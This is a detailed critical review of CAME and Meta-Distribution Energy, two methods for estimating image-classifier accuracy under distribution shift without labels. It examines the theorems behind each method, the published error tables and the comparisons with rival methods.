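The proof relies on three main assumptions. First, altered copies of an image must keep its class. Second, any two images in a class must be linked by a chain of images, each sharing an altered copy with the next. Third, the encoder must give all copies of an image identical features. If cars A and B share a copy showing a wheel, then A, B and that copy all have the same features. Because such chains link every car, the whole class has the same features, and telling images apart becomes the same task as telling classes apart.

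Peng and colleagues call these assumptions mild. They also restate the theorem as holding "in any unseen test data distribution", which goes beyond the original. Wang and colleagues assume the chains exist in the training set and make no claim about a model applied to other data.

### How much the theorem supports

CAME's encoder is not $f^*$, because it minimises a sum in which the contrastive loss may have a weight of only 0.001. For encoders in general, Wang and colleagues prove a weaker bound, with extra terms that grow as the features vary more within a class. These terms can't be dropped. Wang and colleagues describe an encoder that gives all copies of an image identical features but scatters the images at random, regardless of class. Its contrastive loss is as low as possible and it matches every copy correctly, yet with ten classes no classifier built on it would have an accuracy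 noticeably above 10%.

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, give the error terms explicit sizes. Once both losses are on a common scale, the classification loss exceeds the contrastive loss by at most

$$2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{\alpha} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}$$

where $D$ is the number of links in the longest chain within a class, $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between the features of two copies of an image, and $\alpha$ is the chance that two copies belong to different classes. Suppose that $D$ is 2, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 1%, and that the batch has 128 images and so 254 negatives. The three terms are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.17, which add up to 0.97.

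That is a lot on this scale, because the theorem fixes the length of every feature list at 1, which limits how confident the classifier can be. Its loss is 1.38 even with ten perfectly separated and evenly spaced classes, and log 10, or 2.30, when the features contain no information about class. The difference is 0.93, so even with these rather favourable values the bound cannot be used to distinguish a perfect encoder from a useless one.

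The theorem also uses a different classifier from CAME's. Its weights are the class averages of whatever data the theorem is applied to, while CAME's head $h$ keeps the weights it learned in training. Suppose a shift moves the features of all 7s to where the encoder used to put the 1s, and vice versa. The two groups are as compact as before, and the contrastive loss need not change. The deployed head would get every 1 and 7 wrong, although a classifier rebuilt from the new averages would get them all right.

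The theorem also applies both losses to the same features, but in CAME, matching uses the output of the projection head and classification uses the features before it. Chen and colleagues showed that a projection head discards information. A small network could recover an image's rotation 67.6% of the time from the features before the head, but only 25.6% of the time from its output, where guessing gives 25%. A shift could therefore damage information that classification needs but matching does not use.

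Finally, the theorem concerns losses, but CAME estimates accuracy, and a classifier with a lower loss can be less accurate. For example, a two-class classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 on every image is always right, and its loss is 0.67. Another gives the correct class 0.99 on nine images in ten and 0.01 on the tenth. Its loss is lower, at 0.47, but it is right only 90% of the time. The same mismatch affects the contrastive task, because CAME's score is the accuracy of the matching, while the theorem bounds the matching's loss.

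### What happens when the data shift

In an appendix, Peng and colleagues examine shifted data using CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for CIFAR-10 classifiers. They report a contrastive accuracy of 88.47% and show a two-dimensional plot in which the features cluster by class. From this they conclude that the assumptions hold on shifted data and that the within-class variance is negligible.

The high contrastive accuracy is evidence against the theorem's ideal case, in which all images of a class have the same features. In that case, the model could not pick out the right copy among images of the same class. A batch of 128 with ten equally common classes contains about 13 images of each, so the model would have to guess among 13 candidates and be right about 8% of the time. An accuracy of 88.47% means that images of the same class remain easy to tell apart. Their features may still be close together,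 which would keep the extra terms small, but a two-dimensional plot doesn't measure how close they are.

So contrastive accuracy can fall for two opposite reasons. The encoder may represent the new data poorly and place copies of the same image farther apart, which probably lowers classification accuracy too. Or images of the same class may move closer together, which makes matching harder but classification, if anything, easier. CAME's line works only if the first effect dominates on both the sample sets and the new data.

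The second effect, or something like it, appears in comparisons between encoders. Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR at several temperatures, with and without scaling the feature lists to equal length. The version with the highest contrastive accuracy, 92.1%, had the lowest classification accuracy, 57.0%. The best classifier reached 64.4%, with a contrastive accuracy of 87.8%. Zhang and colleagues varied the alterations used in training and found that the InfoNCE loss mostly stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 while classification accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. Rotation prediction ranked encoders much better. Reed and colleagues found a rank correlation above 0.94 between rotation accuracy and classification accuracy across hundreds of encoders.

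CAME's experiments contain a similar reversal. Peng and colleagues tested both the jointly trained network and one that learned to match copies first and to classify afterwards. On CIFAR-10.1, the second network had higher contrastive accuracy than the jointly trained one (94.87% against 88.47%) but lower classification accuracy (61.20% against 80.80%).

These results don't refute CAME, because it keeps one encoder and changes only the images. But they mean that the case for the method rests on measured correlations. In the four setups for which Peng and colleagues tabulate these correlations, they ranged from 0.898 to 0.963 on the synthetic sample sets. Deng and colleagues explained the correlation for rotation by saying that a shift damages features both tasks share. That explanation is informal, but it fits what CAME does better than the theorem does.

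### What CAME saves and what it costs

Once the line is fitted, CAME needs no training images. The evaluator needs the network with both heads, the line's slope and intercept, and the batch size and alterations used in fitting. Peng and colleagues have in mind small devices, such as those in cars, that can't store a training set. Rotation prediction shares this advantage, and the Fréchet distance nearly does. Fitting the line, however, requires running the classifier on the 400 labelled sample sets, or four million images if each set has 10,000, a size that Peng and colleagues used in some tests.

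The main drawback of CAME is that developers have to train the classifier for it from the start, which may affect the classifier's accuracy. Peng and colleagues compare their jointly trained classifiers with the ordinary ones of Deng and Zheng and conclude that the extra task does no harm. Theirs did better on two of five real test sets, by 25 points on USPS and 3 on Caltech, and worse on the other three, including by 6 points on ImageNet. The two groups trained their networks separately, so these differences could have many causes. The same is true on CIFAR-10.1, where CAME's network was right 80.80% of the time and a network of the same design that Deng and colleagues trained with rotation prediction was right 88.15% of the time.

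Peng and colleagues acknowledge that CAME is "not a plug-and-play solution". An ordinary classifier has no projection head, and its encoder has not learned to match copies. Even a network pretrained with SimCLR usually lacks the head, because the standard procedure discards it after training. Someone who downloads a finished model would have to retrain it with the extra task, which requires the training images. The estimate would then apply to the retrained classifier, whose accuracy may differ from the original's.

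## How accurate is CAME in its published tests?

In its published tests, CAME's estimates missed the true accuracy by 0.24 to 2.50 percentage points. Peng and colleagues trained five classifiers and tested the method on nine test sets, each with the same classes as the corresponding training data. They used LeNet-5, a small network, for the MNIST digits, the larger DenseNet-40-12 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a pretrained ResNet-50 for the COCO objects and for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

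Six of the test sets have natural shifts. The three whose names end in C have synthetic shifts, and each contains 95 copies of a standard dataset with fog, motion blur or some other corruption.

| Training set | Test set | True accuracy | Estimate | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN | 23.42% | 23.94% | 0.52 |
| MNIST | USPS | 88.64% | 88.40% | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 80.80% | 80.31% | 0.49 |
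| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | 73.71% | 74.55% | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C | 48.04% | 45.70% | 2.34 |
| COCO | Caltech | 96.08% | 96.88% | 0.80 |
| COCO | Pascal | 85.04% | 85.89% | 0.85 |
| COCO | ImageNet | 82.66% | 83.47% | 0.81 |
| TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet-C | 40.41% | 42.51% | 2.50 |

The nine errors average 1.04 points, and none of the six on natural shifts exceeds 0.85. Estimates this accurate would be good enough for almost any practical decision, but there are several reasons to doubt that CAME does this well in general.

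### The corruption sets

The reported errors on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are probably too low. Each is supposed to be a mean absolute error over 95 corrupted copies, but each equals the difference between the two averages in the table (74.55 − 73.71 = 0.84 and 48.04 − 45.70 = 2.34). A mean absolute error would equal that difference only if all 95 estimates were too high or all 95 were too low. Peng and colleagues more likely averaged first and compared afterwards, which lets opposite errors cancel. For example, if an estimate is 5 points too high for foggy pictures and 5 points too low for blurred ones, the mean absolute error is 5, but the difference between the averages is 0.

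For TinyImageNet-C, the printed averages differ by 2.10 points, but the reported error is 2.50. This may be a misprint, or 2.50 could be a proper mean absolute error, which would be larger than the difference between the averages if most estimates were too high and a few were too low.

These tests also reuse the images that were used to fit the line. CIFAR-10-C consists of corrupted copies of the CIFAR-10 test images, and Peng and colleagues made their sample sets by transforming the same test images. CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C have the same problem. The line therefore already reflects how hard these particular images are to classify. If the CIFAR-10 test set happened to contain many dogs that look like cats, the classifier would confuse them in both the sample sets and the corrupted copies, and the fitted line would reflect those errors. Images from a new camera would include different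 hard cases, which the line would not reflect.

The corruption results show that a line fitted on some transformations of a set of images can predict average accuracy on other transformations of the same images. They don't show how far off CAME is for a single corruption, which the owner of a camera with a foggy lens would want to know.

### The natural sets

The natural test sets contain new images, so they avoid this overlap. But there are only six of them, and the main results give a single estimate for each.

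CIFAR-10.1 has only 2,000 images. The classifier labels 80.80% of them correctly, so the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.88 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 79.1% to 82.5%. CAME's error of 0.49 points amounts to about ten images. An estimate equal to the classifier's exact accuracy on an unlimited number of such images would still differ from the accuracy measured on 2,000 of them by 0.7 points on average. CAME could in principle do better, because it uses the same 2,000 images and may detect how hard they happen to be, but a single result of this size isn't enough to distinguish that ability from luck.

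The digit results look even more delicate. A contrastive accuracy of 14.19% on SVHN gave an estimate of 23.94%, and 42.98% on USPS gave 88.40%, so each point of contrastive accuracy moves the estimate by (88.40 − 23.94) / (42.98 − 14.19) = 2.24 points. The USPS estimate was within 0.24 points of the true accuracy only because the contrastive accuracy was within 0.11 points of the value that would have made the estimate exact.

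The same check reveals an inconsistency in the object results. The three contrastive accuracies were 98.43% for Caltech, 91.74% for Pascal and 90.02% for ImageNet, and they should fall on a straight line when plotted against the three estimates, but they don't. A line through the Caltech and ImageNet figures gives an estimate of 86.21% for Pascal, not the printed 85.89%, which would make Pascal's error 1.17 points instead of 0.85. Matching uses random crops, which can make contrastive accuracy vary between runs, so the printed accuracies and estimates may come from different runs. The 0.32-point discrepancy is a sizable fraction of the reported errors.

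CIFAR-10.1 and SVHN may also be unusually easy tests of accuracy estimation. Sun and colleagues use a regression network to estimate accuracy from a dataset's feature histograms, cluster centres and a selection of widely spread examples. Their method was off by 0.74 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 0.76 on SVHN, close to CAME's errors. On the datasets they collected from the web, its RMSE was 7.02 points for the 20 sets of Flickr photographs and 9.52 for the five sets of digits. Estimates based on the Fréchet distance were also off by less than 1 point on CIFAR-10.1 and SVHN, and by far more on the web collections.

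Peng and colleagues cite that paper but don't report results on its 25 web datasets, which would have been a much harder test and a fairer guide to deployment. They did repeat Deng and Zheng's experiment, which edited the three natural sets of object photographs, and report that the estimates stayed accurate, but this only tests the method on new edits and not on pictures from new sources.

### Changing the set-up

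Peng and colleagues then varied CAME's settings one at a time on CIFAR-10. The errors below appear to be for CIFAR-10.1, since the standard configuration again has an error of 0.49. That configuration uses SimCLR, DenseNet-40-12, a contrastive weight of 0.001 and random seed 0, which fixes the random choices made in training. MoCo and BYOL are other contrastive or closely related methods for learning features without labels.

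| Change from the standard configuration | Pearson correlation (r) on sample sets | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.957 | 0.49 |
| Seed 21 | 0.892 | 0.65 |
| Seed 42 | 0.869 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.853 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.854 | 0.63 |
| VGG-11 | 0.816 | 1.17 |
| VGG-19 | 0.863 | 0.77 |
| MoCo, version 1 | 0.868 | 1.20 |
| MoCo, version 2 | 0.893 | 0.88 |
| BYOL | 0.922 | 0.59 |
| Contrastive weight 0.01 | 0.872 | 0.91 |
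| Contrastive weight 0.1 | 0.946 | 2.87 |
| Contrastive weight 1.0 | 0.953 | 0.71 |
| Contrastive pre-training, then classification | 0.900 | 1.00 |

(For the standard configuration, the paper sometimes gives r as 0.953 and the rank correlation as 0.957, and sometimes the reverse.)

Peng and colleagues conclude that CAME is robust to the choice of network and random seed. The errors support this conclusion, since none of those six alternatives was off by more than 1.17 points. In the whole table, only the contrastive weight of 0.1 gave an error above 1.2 points. However, every row uses the same 2,000 images, so the repeated tests do not average out that test set's sampling error.

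The correlations are less stable. Changing only the seed reduced r from 0.957 to 0.869. The scatter around a fitted line has a standard deviation √(1 − r²) times that of the accuracies. If the sample sets' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the scatter is 2.9 points when r is 0.957 and 4.9 points when r is 0.869.

Yet the error on CIFAR-10.1 rose only from 0.49 to 0.51. The largest error in the table, 2.87, came with one of the highest correlations. A small error on this one test set is therefore poor evidence that the line is good, and a high correlation on the sample sets doesn't guarantee a small error.

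Rotation prediction also had high correlations, which Deng and colleagues measured at between 0.975 and 0.990 for five networks on CIFAR-10. All five were higher than any of CAME's. With the same architecture, DenseNet-40-12, the correlation was 0.981 for rotation and 0.957 for CAME. But the accuracy estimate from rotation's regression line was off by 3.74 points on CIFAR-10.1.

The standard configuration also has the lowest error in every comparison and in further tests of cropping, colour changes and temperature. Peng and colleagues take this as a reason to keep the default settings of whichever contrastive method one uses. Well-chosen defaults might explain the cropping and temperature results, but they can't explain why seed 0 did better than seeds 21 and 42.

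If the configuration was chosen after these errors were known, the choice depended on CIFAR-10.1's labels, and someone with only unlabelled data couldn't have made it the same way. The paper doesn't report whether this happened. The median error of the 13 alternatives, 0.88 points, is probably a better guide to CAME's performance on CIFAR-10.1 than the 0.49 points in the main results.

### The comparison with other methods

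Peng and colleagues state that CAME reduces the estimation error by about 47.2% on average compared with the previous best method, but they don't show the calculation. They may have averaged CAME's percentage reductions relative to the lowest rival error on each test set, since doing this with their published results gives 46.8% if USPS is excluded. On USPS, Deng and Zheng's neural network had an error of 0.03 points, compared with 0.24 for CAME. Including USPS would change the 46.8% average reduction to a 36% average increase. Neither average is very informative, because when errors are this small, a slight difference between them can be a large percentage.

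A more serious problem is that the rival methods were tested on different classifiers from CAME. Almost all of the rivals' estimation errors match figures printed in five earlier papers. One of these is *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), whose method trains several extra networks and counts how often they disagree with the classifier.

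| Rival results | Where the figures come from | How the original test differed from CAME's |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence thresholds and rotation on natural sets | Deng and colleagues | Other classifiers, with 88.15% correct on CIFAR-10.1 instead of 80.80% |
| Fréchet distance on digits and objects | Deng and Zheng | Other classifiers, with 64.08% correct on USPS instead of 88.64% |
| Thresholds, rotation and dataset descriptions on "CIFAR-10-C" | Sun and colleagues | ResNet-44; 30 altered copies of CIFAR-10.1; RMSE |
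| The same methods on TinyImageNet-C | Sun and colleagues | 75 corrupted sets instead of 95; RMSE |
| Ensembles on CIFAR-10-C | Chen, Liu and colleagues | ResNet-34; 19 corrupted sets |
| ATC and other methods based on confidence or disagreement | Garg and colleagues | DenseNet-121 for photographs; a third digit dataset; a 200-class part of ImageNet in place of TinyImageNet |

Some of these differences favor CAME. RMSE is never smaller than the mean absolute error for the same estimates, so the figures from Sun and colleagues look worse beside CAME's than they should. CAME's figures on two of the corruption sets also probably look better because errors cancelled out.

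CAME's advantage over ATC, which counts how many images exceed a confidence threshold, also depends on which ATC results are used. Garg and colleagues report ATC's errors both before and after calibrating the classifier on labelled data, and Peng and colleagues copied the errors from before calibration. In the column headed TinyImageNet-C, the best version of ATC therefore has an error of 5.00 points, twice CAME's 2.50, but after calibration its error was 2.68. Calibration made less difference on corrupted CIFAR-10, where the error fell from 4.21 to 3.87, and on corrupted CIFAR-100, where it rose slightly.

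CAME's published comparison also omits a result that beats CAME on three test sets. One simple rule counts a prediction as correct if its entropy, a measure of how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities, is below a threshold. Deng and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3, and CAME's comparison includes only 0.2. With 0.3, the errors were 0.12 points on Caltech, 0.22 on Pascal and 0.67 on ImageNet, all smaller than CAME's. But they were more than 17 points on both digit sets, and nobody could have known from unlabelled data where that threshold would work. CAME's errors are much more even across datasets, which is a better argument for the method than the 47.2%.

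The published figures aren't enough to show that CAME is more accurate than the best competing methods, because the methods weren't all tested on the same classifiers and test sets.

### Does the extra task make the classifier worse?

An accurate estimate is of little use if producing it requires a worse classifier. Peng and colleagues conclude from these figures that the contrastive task does not harm the classifier. The classification-only networks in the comparison are Deng and Zheng's.

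| Test set | Joint training | Classification only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 23.42% | 25.46% | −2.04 |
| USPS | 88.64% | 64.08% | +24.56 |
| Pascal | 85.04% | 86.13% | −1.09 |
| Caltech | 96.08% | 93.40% | +2.68 |
| ImageNet | 82.66% | 88.83% | −6.17 |

The average for joint training is 3.6 points higher, but only because of USPS. Over the other four sets it is 1.7 points lower.

Settling the question would require comparing two networks trained in the same way, except that only one is trained on the contrastive task. Deng and colleagues made this kind of comparison for rotation prediction, using three network designs, but Peng and colleagues don't report one for CAME.

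### Independent tests

No independent re-test of CAME appears to have been published between 2024 and 2026, so all the evidence for its accuracy comes from the group that proposed it. Later work cites the method, including *Suitability Filter* (2025), a paper on evaluating classifiers after deployment. Peng and colleagues have released their code, so others could re-test CAME, but this takes more work than re-testing most rival methods because each classifier must first be trained with the contrastive task.

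## How does the energy-based method compute its score?

Meta-Distribution Energy (MDE) needs only a classifier's logits, so an evaluator can use it on a finished classifier downloaded from the web, whereas CAME works only for classifiers that were trained on an extra matching task. MDE condenses each image's logits into one number, the energy, and then combines the energies into one score for the whole test set. A line fitted on labelled sample sets converts this score into an estimate of accuracy.

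### The energy of one image

An energy-based model assigns an energy to every possible answer, with lower energies for better answers. The Gibbs distribution, a formula from physics, turns the energies into probabilities. If class $y$ has energy $Z(x,y)$ for image $x$, its probability is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-Z(x,y)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-Z(x,j)/T}}$$

where $T$ is a positive constant, the temperature. Now take a classifier with logits $f_j(x)$. If the energy of each class is minus its logit, this formula is simply the softmax, with the logits divided by $T$ first. Any softmax classifier is therefore already an energy-based model.

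The energy of the image as a whole comes from the denominator. Physicists define the free energy as $-T$ times the log of this sum, which gives

$$Z(x) = -T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}.$$

From here on, "energy" means this quantity, and $T$ is 1 unless stated otherwise. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials sum to 58.3, whose log is 4.07, so the energy is −4.07. The table shows three more invented images.

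| Image | Logits | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | −4.07 |
| Unsure | 1, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.41 | −1.89 |
| Torn between two classes | 4, 4, 0 | 0.50 | −4.70 |
| Unsure, with 10 added to each logit | 11, 10.8, 10.5 | 0.41 | −11.89 |

Peng and colleagues trace the idea to a 2006 tutorial on energy-based learning by Yann LeCun and colleagues. They credit Will Grathwohl and colleagues (2019), among others, with observing that an ordinary classifier is an energy-based model. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), Weitang Liu and colleagues then used the energy to detect individual inputs unlike the training data. In the NeurIPS meta-review, the area chair recommended accepting the paper because its method was easier to use than earlier ones, including Grathwohl's. MDE uses the same energy to estimate accuracy on a whole test set.

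### What a low energy means

The first two rows of the table suggest that a low energy means a confident prediction, but the last two show that it need not. Taking logs of the softmax formula gives

$$Z(x) = \log p_{\max}(x) - f_{\max}(x)$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability and $f_{\max}$ the largest logit. With ten classes, $\log p_{\max}$ is between −2.30 and 0. The energy is therefore never more than 2.30 away from minus the largest logit, and for an image with large logits it is little else. The image torn between two classes has a lower energy than the confident one because it has two large logits instead of one.

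There is an informal reason to expect large logits on images that the classifier gets right. In *MANO*, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) point out that the absolute size of a class's logit is proportional to the distance between the image's features and the surface where that logit is zero. They cite evidence that misclassified inputs tend to lie closer to decision boundaries than correctly classified ones. But the boundary between two classes is where their logits are equal, and the torn image lies exactly on it despite its low energy. Xie and colleagues also warn that a shift can add errors to the logits.

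The last row of the table shows a more basic problem. Adding 10 to every logit of one image lowers its energy by 10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so two networks can have identical probabilities and losses but different energies. For example, some classifiers output the logs of their probabilities instead of raw logits. The exponentials then always add up to 1, so every energy is 0 and can't be used to estimate accuracy.

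Networks that output raw logits usually avoid this problem. The gradients of the training loss with respect to an image's logits always sum to zero, so plain gradient descent keeps the average of the last layer's class weights near its small starting value. An image's logits therefore average roughly zero, and a large logit stands out from most of the others.

### From single images to a test set

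The simplest score for a test set is the mean energy, which Peng and colleagues call AvgEnergy:

$$\text{AvgEnergy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i$$

Here $Z_i$ is the energy of image $i$ and $N$ is the number of images. On CIFAR-10 test images with simulated fog, AvgEnergy rose and accuracy fell as the fog thickened.

Their main proposal, MDE, applies a second softmax. The first kind of softmax compares the classes for one image, and this one compares the images in the set:

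$$\text{MDE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{Z_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{Z_k}}$$

Each image gets a share of the total, and MDE is the average negative log of these shares. Suppose a set has four images with energies of −10, −9, −5 and −2.

| Energy | Share of the total | Minus the log of the share |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.03% | 8.05 |
| −9 | 0.09% | 7.05 |
| −5 | 4.74% | 3.05 |
| −2 | 95.14% | 0.05 |

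The last column averages 4.55, which is the MDE of the set.

The rest of the method is Deng and Zheng's pipeline with MDE as the score. For CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues use the 95 sets of CIFAR-10-C as sample sets, which cover 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. (Their printed formula for accuracy counts wrong predictions instead of right ones, presumably by mistake.)

The energies have to come from the final logits. When Peng and colleagues computed MDE from the outputs of earlier layers, the values from shallow layers all fell in the same range, whether or not the data had shifted.

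### MDE measures spread

The log of a fraction is a difference of two logs, so the definition simplifies to

$$\text{MDE} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{Z_k} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i .$$

For the four images, the first term is −1.95 and the mean energy is −6.5, and −1.95 + 6.5 = 4.55 as before. Now write the sum as $N$ times an average and move $\log N$ to the front:

$$\text{MDE} = \log N + \left[\, \log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{Z_k}\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i \right]$$

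The part in brackets measures how much the energies differ from one another. It is zero if they are all equal and positive otherwise, because the log of an average of exponentials is never below the average of the exponents. For a large set of normally distributed energies with standard deviation $\sigma$, it is about $\sigma^2/2$.

Adding the same constant to every energy leaves MDE unchanged. For example, four images with equal energies have an MDE of log 4, or 1.39, whether the energies are all −10, which would suggest an easy set, or all −2, which would suggest a hard one. MDE subtracts AvgEnergy from another quantity that changes by the same constant, so the overall level cancels, even though that level rose in the fog experiment. If a shift raised every energy by the same amount and made the classifier less accurate, MDE would not change.

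The cancellation also has an advantage, because adding the same constant to every logit of every image doesn't change the predictions and so shouldn't change the score. Offsets that differ between classes do not cancel, however. *TriScore* (2026), which uses energy to detect unfamiliar inputs, notes that some classes get systematically larger logits than others even when the evidence in the image is no stronger. Suppose every dog image has an energy of −10 and every boat image −6. The bracketed term is zero for a set containing only dogs or only boats, but 1.33 for an even mixture. MDE would then change with the mix of classes even if the classifier were equally accurate on both. TriScore subtracts the average logits on familiar data before computing the energy, which removes these offsets but requires some familiar data.

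Peng and colleagues also sorted the CIFAR-10 images by energy. Each energy band contained a fairly even mix of classes on unshifted data, but the shares of some classes, such as dogs and horses, varied much more from band to band on shifted data.

### The least confident images dominate

The image with an energy of −2 supplies 95% of the sum in the first term, so that term is almost equal to −2. MDE is therefore roughly the gap between the highest energy and the mean energy. It is never smaller than this gap and exceeds it by at most log *N*.

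MDE can be more sensitive than AvgEnergy to one image that is very different from the rest, although Peng and colleagues describe it as the smoother summary of a dataset. If 10,000 images all have an energy of −12, MDE is log 10,000, or 9.21. If the energy of one image then rises to −2, perhaps because the picture is blank, MDE rises to 10.37, while AvgEnergy rises by only 0.001. Real energies vary, so a single blank picture would usually change MDE less than this, but MDE still depends heavily on a small part of the set.

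The effect of any one image follows from the derivative of the formula:

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{MDE}}{\partial Z_i} = \frac{e^{Z_i}}{\sum_k e^{Z_k}} - \frac{1}{N}$$

Raising an image's energy increases MDE only if the image's share of the total is above average. In the set of four, the average share is 25% and only the last image exceeds it, so slightly raising the energy of any other image would reduce MDE. MDE can therefore fall when a classifier becomes less sure of most of its predictions.

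### Why MDE can rise with accuracy

Peng and colleagues report that accuracy and MDE rise and fall together across the classes of a dataset. Their tables don't show the direction of the relationship across whole datasets, because they list positive correlations even for the Fréchet distance, which should fall as accuracy rises. It isn't obvious why a wider spread of energies should go with better predictions.

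The likely reason is that energies have an upper limit but no lower limit. The log of the summed exponentials is never less than log *K* plus the average logit, so if each image's logits average zero, no energy can exceed −log *K*, which is −2.30 with ten classes. On familiar data, a network gives many easy images very large logits and very low energies, while a few hard images have energies near the limit. A shift such as blur weakens the features, which raises the energies of the easy images, but those of the hard images can't rise much further. The energies therefore become more similar, and MDE falls along with accuracy.

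These invented sets of four images show both this pattern and how it can break down:

| Energies | AvgEnergy | MDE |
|---|---|---|
| −10, −9, −5, −2 | −6.50 | 4.55 |
| −6, −5, −4, −2 | −4.25 | 2.44 |
| −10, −10, −9, −9 | −9.50 | 1.51 |
| −2, −2, −2, −2 | −2.00 | 1.39 |

From the first row to the second, the easy images lose much of their advantage, and MDE falls from 4.55 to 2.44. The third row, where every energy is low, is probably the easiest set, but its MDE is close to that of the hardest. If a shift turned the third set into the first by damaging only half the images, MDE would triple while accuracy fell.

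So MDE falls with accuracy when a shift affects most of the images, but it can rise as accuracy falls when a shift affects only some of them. The fitted line reflects whichever pattern the sample sets contain. Corruptions such as fog and noise are applied to every image in a set, so they mostly make MDE fall with accuracy. A natural test set can have a different mix of easy and hard images, and the formula does not guarantee that it will follow the same line.

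### The score depends on the number of images

Duplicating every image in a test set doesn't change the accuracy or AvgEnergy, but it doubles the sum in the first term of MDE, so MDE rises by log 2, or 0.69. This increase comes from the $\log N$ in the rewritten formula. The lowest possible MDE is $\log N$, which is 9.21 for 10,000 images and 7.60 for 2,000.

A difference in set size can make an estimate badly wrong. Suppose that the sample sets have 10,000 images each and that their energies are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 where accuracy is 90% and 1 where it is 60%. The MDEs are 11.21 and 9.71, so the line rises by 20 percentage points per unit of MDE. Suppose also that an unlabelled set has 2,000 images, a standard deviation of 2 and a true accuracy of 90%. Its MDE is 7.60 + 2 = 9.60, so the line gives an estimate of 58%, which is 32 points too low solely because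 the set has fewer images.

The published tests also used sets of different sizes, with 10,000 images in each CIFAR-10-C set and 2,000 in CIFAR-10.1. Peng and colleagues describe no correction for this, although their formula for a rival score, the nuclear norm, divides by a term that includes $N$. Xie and colleagues also scale their own score so that it doesn't depend on test set size. MDE's low published error on CIFAR-10.1 (0.86 points) suggests either that the calculation corrected for set size somewhere, or that MDE varied so widely among the sample sets that a difference of 1.61 hardly mattered. It is unclear from the paper whether the released code makes a correction.

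Evaluators can avoid the problem by drawing the same number of images from every set. Subtracting log *N* only partly fixes it, because the rare images with the highest energies strongly affect the bracketed term. A small set often contains none of them, so that term also tends to be too low.

A set of one image has an MDE of zero, whatever its logits, because the image's share of the total is 100%. Peng and colleagues write that a "one-sample version of MDE" would be ideal, but the current formula can't provide one.

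### Theorem 3.1

Peng and colleagues support the method with a theorem meant to link MDE to the classification loss, and through the loss to accuracy. The proof uses the cross-entropy loss, which they call the negative log-likelihood, and is easiest to follow with $T = 1$.

The loss on image $i$, whose correct class is $y_i$, is minus the log of the probability of that class:

$$L_i = -f_{y_i}(x_i) - Z_i$$

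The image's own contribution to MDE is

$$\text{MDE}_i = -Z_i + \log \sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{Z_k}.$$

Subtracting the loss cancels the image's energy and leaves

$$\text{MDE}_i - L_i = f_{y_i}(x_i) + \log \sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{Z_k}.$$

Equation 23 of the paper is the average of this difference over the data, and it is correct. Equation 24, which is supposed to give the difference for a single image, instead has

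$$\text{MDE}_i - L_i = f_{y_i}(x_i) + Z_i .$$

The sum over all the images is gone, leaving only the term for image $i$. Peng and colleagues then let the temperature approach zero, where the energy becomes minus the largest logit, so the difference becomes the logit of the correct class minus the largest logit. This is zero if the classifier is right and negative if it is wrong. From this, they conclude that MDE is connected to accuracy.

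Dropping the sum is valid only if image $i$ is the whole test set. In that case, MDE is zero and the right-hand side of equation 24 is minus the loss. The equation then shows only that, at very low temperatures, the loss on an image is near zero when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong. This is true of any softmax classifier and unrelated to MDE, and checking it requires the correct label.

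With more than one image, the theorem is false as stated. In the earlier example with energies −10, −9, −5 and −2, suppose the classifier is right about the first image and that image's energy comes almost entirely from a logit of 10 for the correct class. The loss is then close to zero, but the contribution to MDE is 8.05. The difference is about 8, although the theorem requires it to be zero for a correct prediction. The proof divides the energies by $T$, so lowering the temperature makes the difference larger. At a temperature of 0.1, it would be about 80.

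If we keep the sum, the result for a whole set is

$$\text{MDE} = \text{mean loss} + \text{mean logit of the correct class} + \log \sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{Z_k}.$$

This equation holds for any classifier and any labels, so it is uninformative. Changing the labels changes the mean loss and the mean logit of the correct class by equal and opposite amounts, so MDE stays the same. For example, the 400 handwritten shapes that could be 1s or 7s give the same MDE either way.

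The theorem also suggests that MDE closely follows the loss and so rises as the classifier gets worse, but MDE is supposed to rise as the classifier gets better. The contributions of the four images show the same conflict. The image with the lowest energy, which the classifier is probably most likely to get right, contributes 8.05, and the one with the highest energy contributes 0.05.

The paper's assumptions don't help either. It assumes a well-trained classifier that gives the correct class a lower energy than any wrong class, by some margin, but the evaluator doesn't know whether this holds on new data. If it held for every new image, the accuracy would be 100%.

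The evidence for MDE is therefore experimental, as it is for CAME. Peng and colleagues report very high correlations on corrupted images, but Xie and colleagues found almost no correlation (an average R² of 0.045) on PACS, a collection that includes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

### Does the temperature matter?

Peng and colleagues present the temperature $T$ as built-in calibration that protects MDE from overconfident classifiers. Developers normally set a classifier's temperature by choosing the value that makes its confidence match its accuracy on labelled data. MDE uses $T = 1$ by default, which leaves the logits unchanged.

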